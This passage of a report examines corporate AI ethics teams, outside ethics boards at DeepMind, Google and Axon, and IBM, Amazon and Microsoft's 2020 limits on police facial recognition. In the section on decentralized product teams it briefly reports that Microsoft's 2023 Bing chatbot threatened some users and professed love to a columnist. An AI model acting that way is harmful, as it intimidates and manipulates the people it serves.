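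There are less cynical reasons to work on bias. It was a real harm, civil rights groups had sued Facebook over it, and it is easier to measure than a news feed's effect on politics. Other teams at Facebook were also assigned to deal with misinformation. Still, the group was created to study the social effects of the company's algorithms, and it had left out what was probably the largest effect.

The team later moved toward legal compliance. One insider said its purpose was to make sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again," according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost, Responsible AI Team Shrinks*, a summary of a Business Insider report. Jerome Pesenti, the former head of Meta's AI group, considered the change reasonable. The team also published more than 20 "system cards," which explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to recommend.

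A focus on compliance limits what a team can examine, but it can make the company more likely to act on the team's findings. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta had to change how it delivered housing ads so that the people who saw an ad would more closely match those the advertiser had made eligible to see it. No advisory team at Meta is known to have brought about such a large change to the advertising business.

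In November 2023 Meta broke up what remained of its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that develops generative AI products, and the rest moved to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team*. Meta said it was still investing in safe AI and that the new arrangement would scale better.

### Twitter's cropping audit

Twitter's machine learning ethics team produced the best public example of an audit connected to a product change. Since 2018 Twitter had cropped large photos in its timeline using software that predicted where people would look first and centered the crop there. In September 2020 users posted tests in which the software seemed to favor white faces over Black ones.

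The team tested this by pairing photos of people from different groups and recording which person the software chose. Neutral software would choose each group equally often. Twitter's software favored women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%. It favored white women over Black women by 7% and white men over Black men by 2%. The team also checked the complaint that the software focused on women's bodies, and found that about three in 100 pictures of either sex were cropped around something other than the head, often something like the number on a sports shirt.

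These differences were smaller than many users had suspected. Twitter could have tried to adjust the model, but the team argued that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. By the time the team published the audit and its code on May 19, 2021, Twitter had already started showing most single photos uncropped in its mobile apps. That summer the company offered outsiders cash prizes for finding other biases in the cropping software, and the winner showed that the software tended to select slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces.

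Users deserve much of the credit because they found the problem, and Twitter had promised to rely less on automatic cropping before the audit came out. The change was also easy to make. The same team also helped study how Twitter ranked the timeline, which mattered much more to the business, and those results were harder to act on. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified politicians on the right more than those on the left. Twitter published this finding in October 2021 but said it needed more research to explain it.

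Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and fired its ethics team about a week later, when he laid off around half of the company. He said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. Unlike Microsoft and Meta, he didn't claim that product teams would take over the work, and the team had no clear successor.

### Whether the work is better spread across product teams

Product teams know about a feature before anyone else, while it is still easy to change, and a central team of 30 people could never look closely at 2,500 releases a year. Microsoft's 2026 report describes how developers testing an image generator called MAI-Image-1 found that a harmless request, such as people jumping on a trampoline, could produce pictures of children nobody had asked for. They made the filter stricter, although this meant blocking some innocent pictures. A reviewer who saw only a summary of the product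 would probably have missed the problem.

The same case shows the main disadvantage, which is that product teams have stronger reasons to deal with harm to their users than harm to people who never use the product. The developers of MAI-Image-1 and its successor named violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks, but not the imitation of living artists, even though the second model now runs in Bing Image Creator, the product that Ethics and Society had warned about in 2022. Microsoft may handle the issue elsewhere. Since 2023 it has promised to defend customers of some of its AI products against copyright claims, but this doesn't protect the artists.

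Meta made the most explicit case for decentralizing AI work in June 2022, when it gave its product groups responsibility for their own AI systems. Meta (2022) argued that the "last mile" between AI specialists and the product could be too far in a central organization, but its argument was about adopting AI faster. Under the same plan, the recommendations and advertising teams moved to product engineering, while Responsible AI moved to a separate group called Social Impact. Meta did not place its ethics staff alongside its product teams until November 2023.

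At Meta, teams of experts used to assess the privacy and safety of new features, and a feature could not launch until they had approved it. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, citing internal documents from 2025, product teams would in most cases fill in a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" from an AI system, with a list of requirements. Developers would then confirm for themselves that they had met the requirements, according to heise online's *Internal documents*. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used people for new and complex issues, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and said that technology could now handle routine work (Shibu, 2025, *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes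 Over Jobs*).

An exception for the European Union, where the law is stricter, suggests that legal requirements still limit how much Meta can hand over to its product teams.

Microsoft spread its ethics work across product teams less fully than Montgomery's speech implied. It placed "responsible AI champions" in its product groups, but it also kept a central Office of Responsible AI with its own rules and reviewers. It cut the team that worked between them, which had helped designers work out what the principles meant for a new kind of product. The office's survival is therefore evidence for combining central oversight with staff in product groups, but little evidence of how product teams would do without a central office.

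To show that product teams do the job better, a company would need to publish results from before and after the change. The most useful would be:

- How many launches its reviewers changed, delayed or refused, and what the problem was.
- How often an executive overruled them.
- How many serious problems the company found before release, and how many came to light only afterward.
- How many people in the product teams have ethics or safety as their main job, and who decides on their promotion.

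Neither Microsoft nor Meta has published a comparison of this kind, and single incidents can't replace it. In February 2023, when Ethics and Society was down to seven people, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Within two weeks the company limited the length of conversations. Nobody knows whether the cuts were to blame. The Office of Responsible AI was still there and hadn't prevented the problem, and an ethics team of 30 might have missed it too.

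Microsoft has begun to publish figures for problems found after release. Its security response center received more than 11,000 AI-related and other submissions in 2025, of which over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. It classified 13% of cases as harm caused by AI and 28% as not a vulnerability. Most of these figures concern security, and a rise could mean only that Microsoft had released more products or that more people were testing them. But comparing them with the number of releases each year could help show whether its reviews are catching more problems before release.

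## Outside boards at DeepMind, Google and Axon

The ethics teams at Microsoft, Meta and Twitter worked for managers who could move or dismiss them. Members of an outside board have jobs elsewhere, so they can criticize a company without risking their careers. Between 2014 and 2019, DeepMind, Google and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, promised or set up four boards to oversee their AI work. DeepMind's health panel and Google's council both closed, most of Axon's board resigned, and it is unclear what became of DeepMind's first board.

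| | DeepMind ethics board | DeepMind Health review panel | Google advisory council | Axon AI ethics board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life span | Promised in January 2014, end unknown | February 2016 to November 2018 | March 26 to April 4, 2019 | April 2018 to the resignations of June 2022 |
| Members | Secret, but reportedly included the three founders | Nine outsiders, unpaid at first | Eight outsiders, one of whom withdrew | 12 or 13 outside experts |
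| Power | Reportedly control of any human-level AI | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Access to information | Unknown | Staff, systems and unredacted contracts | Never met | Plans for future products |
| Public reports | None known | Two | None, though Google planned one | From 2019 |
| Budget | Unknown | £50,000 a year, later increased | No figure announced | Unknown |
| Cause of ending | Unknown | Google took over the health work | Protests over its members | Axon's plan for Taser drones |

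### DeepMind's secret ethics board

Google agreed to an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. More than four years later, DeepMind still wouldn't say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met, according to *deep mind* (2018), a blog's copy of a Guardian article. The only on-the-record answer the newspaper had received was from January 2016, when Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said, "We have convened our ethics board." That could mean the board had met, or only that DeepMind had chosen its members.

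*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 article in 1843 magazine, gives the fullest account of the board's powers. An anonymous source familiar with the purchase told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. If DeepMind ever built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, the agreement would give the board control over its core technology, according to the source. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind wouldn't answer detailed questions about the agreement.

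That would be far more power than the other three boards had, but it covered only a technology that did not yet exist, and it would apply only once someone decided that the technology had arrived. Hodson describes no power over DeepMind's existing products, or over sales of its technology to armed forces, which DeepMind employees protested in 2024. Because the founders were members, the board was also better suited to protecting DeepMind from Google than to overseeing DeepMind on the public's behalf.

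DeepMind spent years trying to get more legal independence from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders wanted a structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single corporation would control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks without agreeing, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of a Verge article about the Journal's report. DeepMind had a weak bargaining position because it depended on its owner's money. According to Hodson, it lost £282 million in 2017 after spending £200 million on staff alone.

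Hodson also described informal sources of influence, such as the loyalty of Hassabis's researchers and the good publicity that DeepMind's discoveries brought Google. These depended heavily on Hassabis. In August 2026 he stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor reports to Google's chief executive. Jeff Dean, whom employees had asked to stop the Pentagon agreement, announced at the same time that he was leaving to start a company.

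Hassabis said the change would give him time to concentrate on the big picture, so he may still have a lot of influence. He also told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand." The 2014 agreement would start to matter when AGI is close, but it is unclear whether the agreement still applies.

### The health panel

DeepMind was much more open about its work with hospitals. In February 2016, it launched DeepMind Health and announced an Independent Review Panel. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge, picked nine people he had never worked with. He wrote that DeepMind needed people who would "yell at us." The panel included Julian Huppert, a former member of the British parliament who became the chair, and Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

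The panel had unusual freedom. Members signed no secrecy agreement and could speak freely to the press. They set their own agenda, and their only duty was to publish an annual report. They also hired outside experts without asking DeepMind, which covered the costs. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, somewhat over its £50,000 budget, according to its first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017).

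The money paid for a legal opinion, a security audit, reviews by medical specialists and a usability study of Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to possible kidney damage. The auditors found 11 security weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The usability study found that clinicians couldn't work the screen while wearing surgical gloves.

The most serious complaint was about the records of 1.6 million patients, which the Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind to test Streams. The panel's lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. Britain's information commissioner, who ruled against the hospital the same week, agreed about DeepMind's role. The panel had no authority over the hospital and left the rest of the matter to the commissioner.

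Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should copy the arrangement, though he wanted an open application process for future members. Quartz was more critical, reporting that the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. Their confusion was partly understandable, since Streams did not yet use any AI.

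DeepMind acted on much of the panel's advice. It dealt with the security weaknesses, hired a specialist in data rules and published new hospital contracts. In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) wrote on DeepMind's behalf that the reviewers' challenges "make us better."

Many of DeepMind's promises went beyond what the law required. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked what would happen to these promises if Alphabet ordered DeepMind to do something else, or if a new chief executive took over. The panel recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make its commitments reliable even when they were not legally binding.

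That was in June 2018. In November Google took over the health work for its new Google Health division, and the review panel ended, according to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. Hodson found through freedom of information requests that DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google "accounts, products or services."

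Hodson thought Google's takeover seemed to break that promise. DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that turning Streams into a Google service did not mean Google could use the data for other products. Huppert, whose term as chair had ended, was also confident that the hospitals would keep strict control. These assurances may have been right, but the reviewers who could have checked them no longer had access.

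### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, to help it with hard cases under its AI Principles. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) listed eight members. Five were academics: the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the mathematician Bubacarr Bah, and the AI researchers Joanna Bryson and De Kai. The others were William Burns, a former diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

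The council was going to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Google did not mention a budget or any decision-making power for the council in its announcement.

Thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the company to remove James over what they called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" views, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Gibbens's appointment also bothered employees who had protested military work, Neowin's *Google kills off its AI ethics council just a week after formation* reported. Acquisti declined his seat within days, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*.

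On April 4 Google told Vox that it was ending the council (Piper, 2019, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*). The company said the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

There was a good case for a politically mixed council. People of every political view use Google's products, and both American parties write laws that affect the company. Conservative lawmakers could easily have dismissed advice on surveillance or military AI from a council made up only of academics. A council also becomes less independent of the company if employees can remove any outsider they strongly disagree with.

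But the employees objected to James's record as well as James's party. Google wanted the council's advice on fairness in machine learning, and the employees believed James opposed fair treatment for some of the people unfair software might harm. Google could probably have found a conservative expert on technology or civil liberties without that record. It could also have replaced James and kept the other members, but it closed the council.

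Google lost some useful criticism because of the dispute. Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, wrote that the members had expected to spend a full day of their first meeting testing a proposed policy on face recognition. She estimated that this was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them, so the company was asking each member for no more than about four days. Even without the protests, the council would have had time to examine only a few of Google's decisions.

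### Axon's board and the Taser drone

Axon's board lasted four years and had a clearer effect on products. Its members were experts in technology, policing and privacy, and the legal scholar Barry Friedman chaired it. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on police body cameras because the technology wasn't reliable enough. Axon agreed, a year before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made their own pledges about police use of face recognition.

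The members described their other results in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They wrote that Axon had still not put face recognition in any product, had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, had supported laws on license plate readers, and had set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. The members were judging their own work, but they were resigning in protest and had little reason to flatter Axon.

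The 2019 advice was based on face recognition being unreliable, so it would give Axon less reason to hold back as the technology improved.

In spring 2022 the board considered a small trial of a drone carrying a Taser. Police would use it only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the trial, but set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead. The board had just started work on a public report.

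On June 2, shortly after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a much larger plan. It wanted to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, surrounded by surveillance cameras that could stream live video. The board members had warned Axon against constant live surveillance for years, and they thought the drones had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings. They had pleaded with the company not to make the announcement, and Axon had not consulted them as it had committed to do.

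Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, believed that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss it, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Friedman pointed out that the company was at least a couple of years from having anything to deploy, as Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported. Axon therefore had time to consult its board before publishing the idea, though publishing it so early also gave people time to object.

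Nine members announced their resignations on June 6, and Axon paused the project. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) counted 13 board members, though only 12 had voted on the trial. Only eight had voted against it, so at least one of the nine had not opposed a small test and must have resigned over the larger plan or the way Axon announced it.

### What resigning can achieve

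The resignations probably helped stop the drone, but Axon also faced objections on social media. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director had been on the board, thanked those critics as well as the board members. It described the plan as thwarted "for now."

Axon could give way more easily because its drone was years from completion, so the company lost little by dropping it for a while. By contrast, the Google employees who resigned in 2026 over the classified use of Gemini were objecting to a contract Google had already signed.

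By resigning, the nine members also lost their access to Axon's plans, which they had valued because it let them warn the public and lawmakers early. Axon later bought a maker of military drones, according to Reilly's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. The purchase doesn't prove that Axon revived the Taser drone, but if the members had stayed, they might have been able to find out whether it did and tell the public.

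A quiet resignation achieves much less than a public one. Mike Bracken, one of the original health reviewers, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for real oversight, several people told Hodson. He had asked Suleyman to give members powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's 2018 report lists Bracken as one of three departing members and mentions no disagreement, so the public didn't learn of his objection until Hodson's article in 2019.

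Huppert disagreed with Bracken. He told Hodson that the panel's governance was "more radical" because its members could speak openly, whereas directors have a duty of confidentiality. That freedom let the panel warn the public in June 2018 that Alphabet might override DeepMind's promises, but the panel had no power over the company's decisions, so it had no say when Google took over in November.

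### The powers a board needs

A company gives up little by letting an outside board publish freely, and that freedom makes the biggest difference to outsiders. The health panel and Axon's board both had it, and theirs is the only work outsiders can assess. DeepMind's ethics board may have met often and given excellent advice, but outsiders can't tell. Google's plan to publish a summary of its council's discussions would have been weaker, because the company would have decided what to include.

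A board also needs money it can spend without permission. The health panel's members said they lacked the expertise to assess DeepMind's security, so without a budget they would have had to rely on the company's assurances. Their first-year spending was about 0.03% of what DeepMind spent on staff in 2017. Paying members is more awkward because it could compromise their independence. The panel asked for an honorarium because the unpaid workload was unsustainable, and in 2018 it settled on £6,157 a year for each member. That is probably too little to sway anyone, and it makes membership possible for people whose employers won't donate their time.

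Control over appointments is a bigger threat to independence. Suleyman chose the first health reviewers himself. Under the 2018 rules, a joint committee would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. The company could have let existing members choose, or accepted Shah's idea of open applications. Requiring companies to give notice before closing a board and to let it publish a final report would help even more. The health panel had spent two years learning about DeepMind's hospital work, and patients most needed that knowledge when Google took over the work.

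None of the three advisory boards had a formal right to stop a product. Companies have some legitimate reasons to refuse such a right, since outsiders don't suffer the consequences of a bad veto and nobody elected them. A right to delay would be easier for companies to accept. A company could promise in a contract not to announce a product in a sensitive area until the board had reported, and to explain publicly why it rejected any advice. Axon would then have had to wait for a report its board had already started. Smith complained that the members resigned before the company could address their technical questions, and a delay would also have given it time to do so.

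## The 2020 pledges on facial recognition for police

In 2019, Axon agreed to keep face recognition off police body cameras, on the advice of its outside board. In June 2020, three much larger companies, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, limited their own sales of the technology within four days of one another. IBM ended a type of product for all customers, not only the police, and Amazon's pledge was due to expire after a year. Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, treated the pledges as much the same.

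| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What it left open | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, June 8 | Stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software | Existing clients, and arguably systems built for one customer | IBM says it kept the pledge; critics point to a British contract |
| Amazon, June 10 | No police use of its Rekognition service for one year | Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims | Extended in 2021 with no end date |
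| Microsoft, June 11 | No sales to US police departments until a national law governs the technology | Police in other countries, and arguably US federal agencies | In force, because there is still no such law |

### What prompted the pledges

Police use facial recognition mainly to identify people from photos. The software turns a photo of a face into a set of numbers and looks for similar sets in a database, such as one made from arrest photos. The best-known audit, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested commercial software on a simpler task, guessing a person's gender. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labeled each by gender and skin type, and ran them through the software.

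Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of the darker-skinned women, Megvii's 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. All three were roughly 90% accurate overall, so the gap became visible only when the researchers split the results by group.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon's Rekognition in 2019 and found that it misclassified the gender of about 31% of darker-skinned women. It was almost flawless on light-skinned people, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*. Amazon disputed the research. Guessing a person's gender is different from matching two photos, so the audits don't measure how often police would get a false match. But they did give police a strong reason to check for the same weakness before relying on a match.

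The audits had been public for more than a year when a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. During the protests that followed, activists worried that facial recognition could lead to unjust arrests of demonstrators (Reuters, *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year*). In his letter to Congress, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed using the technology for "mass surveillance, racial profiling" and violations of basic rights (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*).

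Amazon gave no specific reason for its pause. Access Now credited years of pressure from campaigners and investors, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* notes that shareholders had voted on proposals about Rekognition two weeks earlier. The protests explain the timing better than the audits do, because Amazon had been planning to keep its police customers. In 2022, it told shareholders that it had consulted law enforcement customers and civil society groups in early 2020 about stricter legal terms for using the service (Amazon).

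### Microsoft's condition

Microsoft gave up little at first. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company was not supplying facial recognition to any US police department, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft had reportedly turned down a California police department that wanted real-time recognition on body and dashboard cameras.

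The pledge lasts until the United States has a national law "grounded in human rights." Michigan Public (2020) reported that congressional Democrats had just proposed limits on federal officers' use of the technology in a police reform bill. More than six years later, Congress is still considering bills. *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026) reports that five legislators reintroduced one on September 25, 2026. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and make some grants conditional on states passing similar bans. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) explains that agencies would need explicit permission from Congress to use such systems.

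Microsoft's pledge has been durable because it is tied to Congress passing a law, so the company never has to decide whether to renew it. If Congress does pass one, Microsoft itself will judge whether the law is sufficiently grounded in human rights.

Microsoft has also made the pledge easier to enforce. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply before using its facial recognition, and gave existing customers a year to get approval (Microsoft). It now offers the service only to customers who work directly with its account teams and register a permitted use. Its access policy bars use "by or for U.S. police departments," which also covers a contractor that runs searches on a department's behalf.

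In 2024 Microsoft revised the rules for a different product, the Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. It first published a ban on any use by US police, then quickly narrowed the ban to facial recognition, according to Dataconomy. It also banned police everywhere from using the service for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition*. The worldwide rule doesn't cover fixed cameras or searches of stored photos, so police outside the United States have fewer restrictions.

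It is less clear whether Microsoft's pledge covers American federal agencies. In 2023 its website referred to "state or local police," which leaves out the FBI and the immigration agencies. The current phrase, "U.S. police departments," could include or exclude them.

### Amazon's moratorium and the FBI

In May 2021, a few weeks before its one-year pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice," according to *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*. Amazon gave no explanation. The moratorium was still in Amazon's service terms in May 2026, but it covers only the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature by "police departments in connection with criminal investigations," and exempts searches for missing persons (AWS).

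In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was in the "initiation" phase of a project using Rekognition. The campaign group S.T.O.P. accused Amazon of breaking its moratorium, but the accusation remains unproven. Rekognition can analyze images without comparing faces, and neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI was using facial recognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*.

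Even if the FBI did compare faces, Amazon could argue that the FBI is not a police department. The service terms give this reading some support. Another clause, just before the moratorium, sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on an identification that could affect someone's civil liberties.
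- The agency must train its staff to use the system and interpret its results.
- The agency can't keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in an emergency.
- The agency must publicly disclose how it uses facial recognition.

Amazon links to a statement from the FBI as an example of such a disclosure. If the moratorium already covered every law enforcement agency, these rules would apply to almost nobody. Amazon may have written them for when the moratorium ends, but it could settle the question by stating whether the moratorium covers federal agencies.

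Armed forces are outside the moratorium too. Citing leaked documents and military sources, The Guardian reported in November 2026 that Israel's military had uploaded 3.5 million photos of Palestinians to Amazon's servers for a facial recognition project using Rekognition. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, the military reportedly used Rekognition early in the Gaza war to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. The military declined to comment, and Amazon said it doesn't discuss customers without their consent.

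Even if the report is right, Amazon did not break its promise, which did not cover armies. The promise came out of concern about wrongful arrests in American cities, and it did not protect people at checkpoints in Gaza. Amazon also told The Guardian that it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud. If so, it would have trouble noticing a police department that ignored the moratorium. Microsoft at least vets customers before they start.

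### IBM's British contract

IBM's pledge has caused the most serious dispute. On June 28, 2023, three years after Krishna's letter, the company signed a contract with Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. The contract covers a platform that matches fingerprints and faces against government databases. It runs for five years, with an option for three more, and is worth £54.7 million before tax, according to a correction by the Home Office (2023).

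The Home Office's award notice (2023) lists five stages of work. The first two cover fingerprints, the next two move immigration and passport records onto the platform, and the last is "facial matching for law enforcement," so police use was a planned part of the contract from the start.

IBM had already made a similar deal in August 2020, two months after the letter. It agreed to build a £7 million system through which British police could search several databases, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*. Police would be able to use the Police National Database's existing algorithm to look for matches.

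An IBM spokesman said the 2023 contract was consistent with the pledge, Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. IBM still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition, he said, and the platform was "not used in mass surveillance." It compared suspects with stored photos and fingerprints, and could not accept video, which systems typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

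In September 2020, IBM had asked the US government for export controls on "one-to-many" systems, which compare one face with a whole database. Wilding noted that IBM considered these the kind of facial recognition with the greatest risk of abuses such as mass surveillance and racial profiling. The British platform is one-to-many. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International told Wilding that no use of such systems is compatible with human rights law, and that IBM should honor its earlier statements. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company of stepping over George Floyd's memory "to chase a Home Office contract."

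Judged only by the wording of its pledge, IBM has a reasonable defence. The platform was custom-built for one ministry, and it searches stored photos rather than scanning crowds. IBM also may not have supplied the face-matching software. The algorithm that Britain intends to use in its new national police service comes from the French company Idemia, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests, and IBM's contract was partly for integrating such software into a larger system.

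But IBM had presented the pledge as a stand against racist policing, and few people who read it in June 2020 would have expected it to allow a face-matching system for police. The letter didn't define "general purpose," so IBM could decide later what the phrase covered. TechSpot found from web archives that Krishna's post about the letter seems to have disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, though the reason is unknown. IBM arguably kept to the wording of its pledge but acted against its stated purpose, so whether the pledge counts as reversed depends on which matters more.

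### What police could still buy

Very few police departments are known to have lost a supplier. Microsoft had no American police customers, and IBM continued to support its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. Amazon never said how many departments used Rekognition, and SiliconANGLE (2020) named only two, in Florida and Oregon. There may have been more, and losing Rekognition could have affected small departments most, since they can try a cloud service without buying equipment.

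Police also had many other suppliers. Clearview AI, which built its database from photos on social media and other websites, was already selling to American police and made no similar pledge. *Vendor pitches facial recognition layer for Flock camera data* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another company, Vidizmo, was offering to add facial recognition to images exported from Flock's license plate cameras. A camera maker that leaves out facial recognition can't necessarily stop its customers from adding it later.

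British police mainly use facial recognition software from NEC, Cognitec and Idemia, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. They have not depended on Amazon or Microsoft for this technology. Police can search more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were also using live recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera.

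Smith had raised this problem when he announced Microsoft's pledge, warning about what would happen if "all the responsible companies in the country" gave up the market, according to City A.M.'s *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police*. The British evidence only partly supports him, because the companies that stayed in the market were not all selling worse software. In government-commissioned tests, the Cognitec algorithm used with the police database performed differently by gender, skin color and age at one common setting. But Idemia's algorithm showed no significant differences between groups at the tested settings, Biometric Update reported.

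Better software also answers only part of the objection. An accurate system is more useful for following protesters, and people can still misuse a correct match or trust a wrong one. In 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union filed two lawsuits, in Maryland and Florida, over wrongful arrests that followed incorrect matches. In Britain, the government has asked the police inspectorate to look for wrongful arrests. As of March 2026, the government still had to test the new national service with police, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament.

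Laws and court rulings can restrict police use of facial recognition no matter which company sells it, which a single company's pledge can't do. Some American cities have banned their police from using the technology. In August 2020 Britain's Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached privacy rights and equality law by using it, and the force stopped for a time. Britain now plans new legislation and an independent watchdog, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

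A company's pledge can still matter without such laws, particularly if the company is a leading supplier, as Axon is for body cameras. Amazon said in 2020 that it hoped its pause would give Congress time to write rules. Six years later, Congress has not passed them, and Amazon and Microsoft could still drop their pledges, as Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

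## What the programs that lasted had in common

Of the 26 programs, teams, boards and pledges in the table, seven are still active in late 2026, including Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on police use of facial recognition. Another two finished as planned. Seven no longer exist as separate efforts within their companies, five closed, and Google reversed one pledge. The outcome of the other four is unknown or disputed.

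| Kind | Program | Promised term | Status in late 2026 | Money and staff | Authority | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | IBM: Science for Social Good | None | Probably closed in 2023 | Volunteers and student fellows | None | Mostly small demonstrations |
| Project | Microsoft: AI for Earth and Planetary Computer | Five years for the grants | Absorbed; free Hub closed | $50 million promised, spending unconfirmed | None | MegaDetector, free data catalog |
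| Project | Microsoft: AI for Good Lab | None | Continues | Not public | None | Models for aid and conservation groups |
| Project | Google: AI Impact Challenge | One round of grants | Completed, then repeated | $25 million | None | 20 funded projects |
| Project | Google: flood forecasts | None | Continues | Not public | None | Forecasts in 150 countries |
| Project | Google: calls to mothers in India | None | Ended in 2025, later use unknown | Not public | None | System for choosing whom to call |
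| Funding | Facebook: Munich institute | Five years | Unknown | $7.5 million promised | None | Unknown |
| Funding | Amazon and NSF: Fairness in AI | Three years | Completed | About $20 million planned | None | Three rounds of research grants |
| Funding | Partnership on AI | None | Continues | $9 million income, 28 employees in 2024 | Guidance only | Guidelines, incident database |
| Team | Google: Responsible Innovation | None | Absorbed in 2024 | About 30 | Reviewed products | Over 500 reviews in 2023 |
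| Team | Google: Ethical AI | None | Absorbed | About 12 | Persuasion | Model Cards, papers |
| Team | DeepMind: Ethics & Society | None | Probably absorbed | 8 at launch, 25 planned | Persuasion | Papers, grants |
| Team | Microsoft: Ethics and Society | None | Absorbed by 2023 | About 30, later 7 | Advice | Design tools, warnings |
| Team | Microsoft: Office of Responsible AI | None | Continues | 400 across the company in 2023 | Binding rules | Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in a year |
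| Team | Salesforce: Office of Ethical and Humane Use | None | Continues | Not public | Reviews; power to refuse unclear | Over 610 reviews in a year |
| Team | Meta: Responsible Innovation | None | Absorbed in 2022 | About two dozen | Advice | Advice on new features |
| Team | Meta: Responsible AI | None | Absorbed in 2023 | Nearly 40, later 25 | Advice | Over 20 system cards |
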